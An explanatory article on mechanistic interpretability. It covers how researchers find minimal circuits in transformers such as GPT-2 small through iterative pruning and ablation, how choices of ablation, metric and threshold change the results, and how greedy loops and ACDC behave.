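# Minimal circuits in neural networks: finding them by iterative pruning, and whether they can be compressed

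## What a circuit is and what it means for one to be minimal or compressible

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, so nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows, and listing the weights does not make it clear. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures by studying the internal parts of networks. Researchers in this field usually study circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as sufficient for one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark.

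One common way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network and disable its parts one at a time. A part stays disabled if the resulting loss of performance on the behaviour is within a set limit, the performance threshold. Otherwise the researcher restores it. The remaining parts form the proposed circuit, which is usually far smaller than the network. Asking whether it could be even smaller raises several questions, which have different answers.

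### The network as a graph

Most recent work on circuits concerns transformers, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how likely it is to come next. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

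Transformers are easier to take apart than they might be because of how these components communicate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running sum, the residual stream. At each position it begins as a vector that encodes the token. Every head and every MLP layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector that determines the prediction is therefore

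final vector = token encoding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs.

Likewise, a head in the tenth layer receives the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so each earlier component contributes a separate part of that head's input. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from one component to another when the first's output enters the second's input.

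Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP layer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a graph in which each head receives edges from every component in earlier layers, each MLP layer also receives edges from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from everything before it. Each head uses its input as a query and a key, which together determine the positions it attends to, and as a value, which determines what it copies. Counting these three inputs separately gives the graph a little over 32,000 edges.

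### Switching parts off

Ablating a part of a model means replacing its activation, the value it computes on a given input, with another value, such as zero, an average over many prompts, or the part's activation on a different prompt. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it and leave the weights unchanged. Faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches the full model's behaviour. To test necessity, researchers ablate the circuit instead, leave the rest of the model intact, and measure how much worse the model performs.

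In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node can be as small as one neuron. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The model still does the task almost perfectly when every other node is frozen at its average activation, so the circuit is faithful. When Gao and colleagues instead ablated the circuits for their tasks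 and kept everything else, performance collapsed, so the circuits are also necessary.

A circuit can be faithful without being necessary. Suppose a model contains two identical parallel sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Each is perfectly faithful on its own, but ablating just one changes nothing because the other still works. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why a faithful circuit can be an incomplete account of a model, and the paper's own results gave reason for concern about this.

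### The indirect object circuit

Those results concern indirect object identification, or IOI, which has since become the most widely used test case for circuit discovery. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

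A three-step procedure is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Strike out any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this procedure. The table gives the heads' roles. The label 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero, and the S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

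| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
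| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move the name when the regular name movers are ablated |

They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its contribution along one path with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. After identifying the name movers this way, they repeated the search for heads that affect the name movers, and so on towards the input. They also tested the roles of individual heads. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

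With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's performance. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in this test, and the model fails at the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed, so GPT-2 small needs more than the circuit's 26 heads for IOI. The model can also do the task without some of those heads. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

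### From pruning to automated discovery

Iterative pruning is older than the search for circuits. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trained small networks, estimated how much the error would rise without each unit, deleted the least relevant unit and trained again. They did this partly to make networks easier to understand, and remarked that someone who wants to describe a network by a few rules may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. In one of their examples, a network with two hidden units had learned a rule and a single exception to it. Deleting the exception's unit would leave a network that can be described in one line and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. Any search that tolerates some loss of performance can discard rare cases in the same way.

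Other researchers have pruned networks for efficiency. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989) deleted unimportant weights to make networks generalise better and run faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from trained transformers one at a time, in order of estimated importance, because trying every combination was impractical.

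The word "circuit" came from work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used it for a set of features (meaningful directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons) and the weights that connect them. They often studied circuits of fewer than a dozen features, such as a car detector that combines detectors for windows and wheels. They picked out the relevant connections by inspection, and Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justified ignoring the others. Hamblin and colleagues pruned an image network to preserve one chosen feature, requiring each weight either to keep its trained value or to become zero, so the connections that remained were already present in the network. A circuit found under such a rule is a frozen circuit.

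The two lines of work were combined in language models. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers who found circuits by hand followed much the same steps. They chose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decided what to count as a part, and then ablated parts until only the important ones were left. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the ablation with an algorithm called ACDC, and adapted two earlier pruning methods to the same task. When GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already identified.

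### Three questions about size

Someone who asks whether a circuit can be made smaller may be asking whether some of its parts can be removed, whether its existing parts can be described more briefly, or whether the model could learn to do the task with fewer parts.

Removing parts from a circuit leaves the weights fixed and continues the original search. Even circuits that experts assembled with care can often be pruned further. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that two of six published circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they approximated the model. A circuit is minimal when nothing more can be removed, and how strict this standard is depends on whether the test covers single parts, groups of parts or every rival circuit in the network. A minimal circuit need not be unique, and Chen and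 colleagues argue that any circuit a search returns is one of many valid realisations of the behaviour.

A circuit is compressible if a shorter description predicts its behaviour about as well as the circuit itself does, and this can be true even when every part of the circuit is needed. The image network that Olah and colleagues studied contains a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Removing one would presumably leave the network unable to detect curves at that angle. Yet the neurons do nearly the same thing, and their incoming weights follow a pattern simple enough that Olah and colleagues could set all the weights of a replacement by hand and largely mimic the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later worked out that reconstruction in full in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

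The three-step procedure for IOI is a candidate for the same treatment because it is much shorter than a description of 26 heads, but it is not clear that it predicts the model's behavior well enough. Wang and colleagues tested passages that mention both names twice, with an extra sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives something away. The procedure eliminates both names in these passages, so it produces no answer. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time, far more often than usual, but it was still right in most cases, which the three steps do not explain.

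Retraining replaces the original model, so it shows how small a circuit some other model could have. Gao and colleagues compared a transformer that had mostly zero weights with an ordinary one that predicted text about equally well, and found that the circuits in the first were roughly 16 times smaller. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model only on a symbolic version of IOI, and one layer with two heads solved it perfectly. Two heads are therefore enough for the bare task, but this doesn't show that 24 of the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit are superfluous. Adhikari's model has a vocabulary of eight tokens and a fixed sentence pattern, whereas GPT-2 small has to recognise the task amid everything else in ordinary English.

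### What a small circuit is good for

Small circuits are useful in practice partly because interpreting a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Understanding a circuit can help predict how the model will behave. One of the circuits, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. More text should dilute the average, so the model should fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed in the same way.

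Small size also makes exhaustive testing possible. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether their 26-head circuit and the full model respond alike to the removal of any subset of those heads, but there are about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. A 12-node circuit has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. A small set of inputs can also be tested in full. Adhikari's version of IOI has only 60 possible sequences, so perfect accuracy there covers every case.

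Still, circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", as Gao and colleagues put it. The count depends on what counts as a part. A single head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights, while a node in the quote-closing circuit is one neuron or channel, so a count of 26 heads can't be compared directly with a count of 12 nodes. A more serious problem is superposition, in which a network uses the same neurons or directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They point out that if one neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A circuit made of only those two neurons would be very hard to understand despite its small size.

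## Choosing the parts, the replacement values and the performance threshold

Before removing anything, researchers must decide what counts as a part, what value to substitute for a disabled part, how to measure performance and how much of it they are willing to lose. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also retested the indirect object circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in Wang and colleagues' own test. Under other methods, the score could rise above 100%, meaning the circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the full model does, or fall below 0%, meaning the wrong name comes out ahead.

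### Heads, neurons, edges and positions

Researchers can use attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts, or they can use smaller parts such as neurons, single channels or features that a second network learns from the activations. Coarse parts keep the search short but can hide which smaller components matter. For example, a circuit that includes one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers as a single node includes all 3,072 of the layer's neurons, whether or not they are all needed.

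The number of edges also depends on how a researcher defines the graph. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) gives all the heads in a layer one common input, so GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges. The graph with a little over 32,000 edges gives each head three separate inputs, so one edge into a layer's attention in the smaller graph stands for 36 edges in the larger one (12 heads times three inputs). A circuit of 100 edges would be 5% of the smaller graph and 0.3% of the larger one.

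Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes the input of only one. A circuit made of selected edges should therefore be tested with only those edges kept, but many studies use a looser test. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the difference on a copying task, in which a run of five random words recurs and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. When they kept only the edges that their searches had selected under every one of five sampling conditions, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. When they also kept every other outgoing edge of the same nodes, it was between 0.51 and 0.99. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.85 in the largest (1.4 billion), where nearly all of the accuracy came from edges that the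 searches had not selected.

Ablating edges is a stricter test of a circuit than ablating nodes, but it can give a higher score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit recovered a larger share of the logit difference.

An edge can also matter at one token position and not at another. Most automated searches ignore this and sum an edge's estimated importance over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislead in two ways. Scores of opposite sign can cancel, so an edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another looks almost useless. An edge that scores 100 at a single position also ranks below one that scores 20 at each of ten positions, even if the first edge is essential at its position.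 To see how often scores cancel, Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges for the indirect object task with and without letting opposite signs offset each other. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with only 3.9% for lists that used one method on different samples of prompts.

Their own method scores each edge separately at each position and includes the connections through which a head moves information between positions. On the task of completing a year with a later one, it found circuits about as faithful as those from a search that ignores positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Such a search has to keep an edge at every position or at none, which explains part of the difference.

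Positions are hard to compare when prompts vary in length. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose the spans. On the year task, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span, whereas the human-made spans separated the century from the last two digits. The small circuits found with Claude's spans were less faithful. When the researchers gave it the tokens that most affected the target model's output, it split the year the same way as the human-made spans, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful. The method still requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order.

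### What to substitute for a disabled part

Senthil Kumar writes ablation as a switch on each edge. Let a be the value that an edge carries on the original, or clean, prompt, and ã the value that it carries on a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but a different correct answer. The switch z is 1 if the edge is open and 0 if it is closed. The component at the receiving end then gets

input = sum over incoming edges of [z × a + (1 − z) × ã].

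Suppose the clean prompt ends "John gave a drink to" and should be followed by "Mary", while the corrupted one ends "Mary gave a drink to" and should be followed by "John". Two edges, A and B, lead into a component. A indicates which name is correct, and carries 3 if it is Mary and −3 if it is John. B indicates that some name comes next, and carries 5 on both prompts. Later layers produce "Mary" if the total is above 5 and "John" if it is below 5.

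With both edges open, the input is 3 + 5 = 8, and the answer is "Mary". Closing A gives (0 × 3 + 1 × −3) + 5 = 2, and the answer changes to "John". Closing B gives 3 + (0 × 5 + 1 × 5) = 8, so the answer is still "Mary". A search that uses this rule, interchange ablation, will keep A and discard B.

Different replacement values lead to different circuits. The table assumes that the answer is "Mary" on half of the task's prompts and "John" on the other half. In the table, a(x) is the edge's value on prompt x, and E is the average over the task's prompts. The ablated model is the full model M with the edge fixed at the replacement value c, and L is its loss measured against M.

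| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | Input with A ablated | Input with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | E[a(x)] | 5 | 8 |
| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is a random prompt | 8 or 2 | 8 |
| Interchange | a(x̃), where x̃ is the matched corrupted prompt | 2 | 8 |
| Optimal | the constant c that minimises E[L(M(x; c), M(x))] | 5 | 8 |

Zero ablation assumes zero is a neutral value, and nothing in training ensures this. In the example, B has no information about which name is right, but setting it to zero makes the model answer "John". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing. An ablation can hurt performance by deleting information the model needs, which is what researchers want to measure, or by inserting a value that later layers misread.

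Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to their usual range, but they leave in place whatever is the same on every prompt, so they test only the computation that varies between prompts. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if they take that prediction as given.

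Miller and colleagues showed how much the choice of ablation matters with tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler, so that the algorithm is known exactly. One of them computes, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The edge from the input to the attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which removes that information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested resampling-based searches against the zero-ablation circuit, and the searches seemed to miss some edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, and made all three search methods work on edges, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

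Interchange ablation requires a second prompt matched to each original, usually token by token. Such matches are easy to make for sentences built from a template, but may not exist for broader behaviours. The replacement values also depend on the original prompt, so they can carry information that helps with the task.

Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with a constant, so it doesn't require matched prompts. Li and Janson start each constant at the part's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent to make the ablated model's loss as low as they can. In theory, no replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it is drawn from, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

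On the indirect object task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. If all four methods delete the same information, most of the loss from ablating a typical component with the other three comes from spoofing, which means passing misleading values to later layers. For circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave 32% lower loss than interchange ablation (with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt), 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation.

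The hand-built circuit also compared better under optimal ablation. Under the other kinds of ablation, Li and Janson's search found circuits with fewer edges and 84–85% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. They conclude that earlier tests had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was. This is plausible, but the search fits the constants and chooses the edges at the same time, so some of the improvement may come from constants that supply what the task needs on every input.

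The best constants depend on which other parts are off, so a search that removes edges one at a time would have to refit them for every candidate. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) avoids this by fitting one vector per component in advance, using separate validation data to decide when to stop. This makes optimal ablation usable in an ordinary search, but a constant that works best when everything else is intact may not be best once hundreds of other parts are off.

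More recent studies find that the replacement value still strongly affects the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for the later-year circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Mean ablation produced a circuit of 28 edges. Using activations from a corrupted prompt instead, and changing nothing else, produced a circuit of 16 edges with almost the same error. Their reported overlap implies that all 16 were among the 28. When they also took the median of the scores across prompts instead of the sum, they got 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28. The results varied less on a subject-verb agreement task, so the sensitivity depends on the behaviour as well as the method.

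A circuit found with one replacement value can fail with another. Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange ablation to find their copying circuits, and in all but the smallest model the circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Under mean ablation, the circuits' accuracy was between 0.14 and 0.68, and under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance.

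The chosen ablation may not remove the behaviour at all, so this is worth checking. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They looked for the parts of its encoder that lead it to write operators such as "log" or "+". For "+", they replaced activations with their average over versions of the formula that had a different operator. Even with every component replaced, "+" was among the model's top three predictions 99% of the time, so no circuit for "+" could be found necessary by that measure.

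### Measuring performance

Besides the logit difference, researchers use accuracy, task loss and KL divergence. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first, either among all tokens or among a few candidates. Task loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. KL divergence compares the circuit's whole output distribution with the full model's. If the model gives token t probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

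Suppose the model gives "Mary" 60%, "John" 10% and "the" 30%, while a circuit gives them 6%, 1% and 93%. "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same, and the circuit passes an accuracy test that considers only the two names. But the circuit would almost always continue with "the", and the KL divergence is high, at about 1.3. The KL divergence can also be low when the circuit gets the answer wrong. If the model gives "Mary" 36% and "John" 34%, and the circuit swaps these figures, the circuit favors the wrong name, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001.

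Van Breda and Acar's results for "log" include cases of this kind. A search to preserve the operator's logit score found a 47-component circuit that never ranked "log" first on held-out formulas, although "log" was in its top two 96% of the time. A search to preserve accuracy found a 50-component circuit that ranked "log" first on 66% of the formulas, compared with 31% for the full model. This second circuit easily passes a test that sets only a minimum accuracy, but it does not behave like the model. KL divergence would count the improvement as an error, so it is the better choice for explaining the model rather than just extracting a part that works.

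The score also depends on how researchers average the metric. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences of the circuit and the model over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Another method is to divide for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.5, or 89%. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores for the indirect object circuit. Its score was higher for one order of the names in the sentence than for the other, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations.

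An average can also hide large errors in both directions. On some prompts the indirect object circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. Haklay and colleagues prefer to report how often the circuit and the model have the same top token, so that a very high score on one prompt can't offset a low score on another.

### Setting the threshold

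An absolute threshold, such as 90% accuracy, ignores how well the full model performs. The smallest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied copied the right word only 30–67% of the time, so a circuit would have to outperform the model to pass. Senthil Kumar instead accepts a circuit if its accuracy is within 0.05 of the accuracy with every edge open. This margin allows a larger relative loss on some tasks than on others. When the model chooses between two names, guessing gives 0.50, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 loses about a tenth of the model's advantage over chance. On a task where guessing would almost never succeed, the same fall loses about a twentieth.

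It also matters whether the threshold limits the total loss or the loss from each removal. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, set at a KL divergence of about 0.0006 for their largest model. The search removed some 78,000 edges, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.50, roughly 800 times the threshold. If every removal had added the maximum, the total would have been close to 50. A limit on each removal therefore does little to limit the total loss, so researchers who use one have to measure the total separately.

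A search can also penalise missing the performance threshold instead of forbidding it. Van Breda and Acar minimise the number of components plus 100 times any shortfall below the target performance. Missing the target by 0.01 adds as much to this total as keeping one more component, so the search will accept a smaller shortfall if that removes a component.

There is no theory for choosing the threshold, so researchers usually try several and compare how performance changes with circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001. They discarded a value if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, then chose one of the remaining values for each model. The next value up or down made the circuit two to three times smaller or larger, so a circuit's size means little unless we know the threshold used to find it.

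Benchmarks avoid choosing a single threshold by scoring the whole curve. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the two scores that *MIB* uses as

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. The two metrics conflict when a circuit outperforms the model. If leaving out the negative name movers raised f to 1.3, this would improve CPR but count as an error of 0.3 in CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls CMD flawed because it penalises methods that correctly identify parts with negative effects. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model good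 at a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes. CMD is closer to the sense of faithfulness used here.

Researchers who choose the smallest of many circuits that pass on one set of prompts will tend to pick some that passed by luck, whichever score they use. Senthil Kumar uses 2,000 prompts for the search, another 2,000 to choose the circuit and 1,000 that he uses only once, at the end. Of the 96 circuits he obtained by retraining models, 91 still met the threshold on the final set, and the other five missed it by a median of 0.009. Held-out prompts test only more examples of the same kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that certifies the result for a continuous range of inputs around each example.

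### What to state when reporting a circuit

Other researchers can reproduce a circuit, or compare its size with another's, only if its authors state:

- the exact model, what counts as a node or an edge, how many there are in total, and which parts stayed on throughout;
- whether the circuit specifies token positions, and whether the test kept only the selected edges or everything that the selected nodes send out;
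- how they made the prompts and any corrupted versions, whether they dropped prompts that the model gets wrong, and how many they used for searching, choosing and final testing;
- the replacement value, including the prompts behind any mean and the training procedure for any optimal constants;
- whether they ablated a clean run or restored clean activations to a corrupted one, since restoring lets information leave the circuit through edges outside it;
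- the formula for the metric, the order of averaging, and the spread across prompts as well as the average;
- the scores of the full model and of the model with everything ablated;
- the threshold, whether it applies to each removal or to the total, how they chose it, and the circuit sizes at neighbouring values;
- how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search on resampled prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 repetitions, and an average overlap above 0.8 (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) before calling a circuit stable. In their own experiments the average was 0.56.

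## Running the pruning loop

Once researchers have settled on the parts, the replacement values, the metric and the threshold, the simplest search takes only a few lines:

```
circuit = all parts of the network
repeat:
    removed_any = false
    for each part p in circuit, in some chosen order:
        ablate p and everything outside the circuit
        measure the loss of performance against the full model
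        if the loss is within the threshold:
            remove p from circuit
            removed_any = true
until removed_any is false
return circuit
```

The loop is greedy, meaning it accepts any removal that passes the test and never undoes it. If a removal fails, the part goes back in, but the loop tests it again on the next pass because other removals may have changed how much it matters. The last pass removes nothing, which confirms that no remaining part can be removed on its own.

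### A network with six parts

Suppose a small network completes the sentence about Mary and John. Part A works out which name is repeated. B uses A's signal to copy the other name to the output. C and D can do the same job as B, but only as a pair, because C finds the name and D copies it. E always adds a little to the correct name's lead, and F always subtracts the same amount. If each letter stands for 1 when its part is on and 0 when it is off, the logit difference is

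score = 4 × A × max(B, C × D) + 0.5 × E − 0.5 × F.

The full network scores 4. If the threshold is a total loss of 0.4, the score has to stay at 3.6 or above. In alphabetical order, the loop runs as follows:

| Pass | Part tested | Score without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Restore |
| 1 | B | 4 | Remove |
| 1 | C | 0 | Restore |
| 1 | D | 0 | Restore |
| 1 | E | 3.5 | Restore |
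| 1 | F | 4.5 | Remove |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | Restore |
| 2 | C | 0.5 | Restore |
| 2 | D | 0.5 | Restore |
| 2 | E | 4 | Remove |
| 3 | A, C and D in turn | 0 each time | Restore |

The loop ends after 13 measurements with a circuit of three parts, A, C and D. It needed a second pass to remove E, because F was still lowering the score on the first pass and removing E as well would have made the score too low.

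The loop tries the parts in reverse alphabetical order and removes F (score 4.5), E (4), D (4) and C (4). It restores B and A because removing either one drops the score to 0. A second pass confirms that the circuit consists of A and B, bringing the total to eight measurements.

Neither circuit can lose another part and still work, but one is 50% larger than the other. When either of two routes is enough, the loop removes a part from whichever it reaches first and then has to keep the other. If the order is random, the loop reaches B before C and D one time in three. It then removes B and has to keep both C and D, which gives the larger circuit.

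Greedy loops also miss smaller circuits in real networks. Van Breda and Acar studied a transformer that writes formulas, using a loop that swept backwards and forwards through the layers until it could remove nothing more. They compared this loop with an evolutionary search, which represents each candidate circuit as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per component, and turns a component off if its number is above 0.5. The search tested 40 candidates in each of 250 generations, drawing each new generation from the region around the best candidates. It evaluates whole circuits rather than removing components in a particular order.

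Van Breda and Acar ran the pruning loop and an evolutionary search on 24 combinations of operator, replacement value and metric. The loop's circuits averaged 83 components, compared with 66 for the evolutionary search, and were larger in 22 of the 24 combinations. They attribute this to early removals that lock the loop into a poor result. They did not compare different removal orders directly, but the explanation fits, because the loop stopped only when no further removal would pass the test. They also ran a deletion loop on the evolved circuits, and it rarely found anything to remove. The disadvantage of the evolutionary search is that it needs 10,000 tests per circuit, whereas one pass of the loop over this network takes fewer than 120.

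### ACDC

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a greedy loop to edges. It visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input, much as researchers do by hand. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from later layers, and replaces each edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. If G is the full model, H is the current circuit and D is the average KL divergence, ACDC removes edge e for good when

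D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.020. If ablating an edge raises this to 0.026, ACDC removes the edge and measures the next one against 0.026.

Working backwards is useful because ACDC has already tested a node's outgoing edges by the time it reaches the node. If it has kept none of them, the node can't affect the output, so ablating the edges into it changes nothing and ACDC removes them all. Unlike the basic loop, ACDC makes only one pass, so it never retests an edge it has removed. The researcher chooses the order in which ACDC tests the edges into a node, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which this order affected the result.

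"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC against five circuits that other researchers had worked out. Over a range of values of τ, it measured what share of each known circuit ACDC recovered and how many other edges ACDC included. By this measure, ACDC beat two adapted pruning methods on indirect object identification, on predicting an end year later than the start year, and on a tiny transformer compiled to reverse lists. On the year task, ACDC found all five types of component in the known circuit.

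The results depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues got a better match on one task, completing a Python function's documentation, by using that task's own metric instead of KL divergence. On the indirect object task, switching to the logit difference made the match worse and caused the search to miss the negative name movers, the heads that make the name they attend to less likely. These heads are like part F in the example, which the loop deletes because the score rises without it. Even with KL divergence, ACDC recovered the negative heads only when τ was very small.

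A circuit that perfectly matches a known one could still be wrong, because the known circuits are uncertain. The reference circuit for the indirect object task has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues expect hand-made circuits like it to include some unnecessary edges and leave out some important ones.

ACDC is also slow. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed it on GPT-2 small with one H100 GPU. It took 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400. The time also grows with the number of edges. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.9 million edges, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 small. If the time per test rose in proportion to model size, one run on CodeLlama-13B with 200 prompts would take about eight years on the same GPU.

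### Faster loops and more careful ones

You can save tests by ranking the parts from least to most important and using binary search to decide how many to remove. The search first removes the least important half. If the result passes, it tries removing three quarters, and if not, one quarter, and so on. About 15 tests are enough for GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges.

The weakness of this method is that it depends on the ranking. Suppose we rank the six parts of the example by how much the score falls when each is ablated alone. Removing F raises the score, removing B, C or D changes nothing, removing E costs 0.5 and removing A costs 4. One possible ranking is therefore F, B, C, D, E, A. Removing the bottom three breaks both routes and fails, removing only F passes, and removing F and B also passes. The search ends after three tests with A, C, D and E, which is twice as many parts as the smallest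 circuit. B, C and D all appear useless because each was tested while the other route still worked. (The next section covers rankings, including the much cheaper ones that use gradients.)

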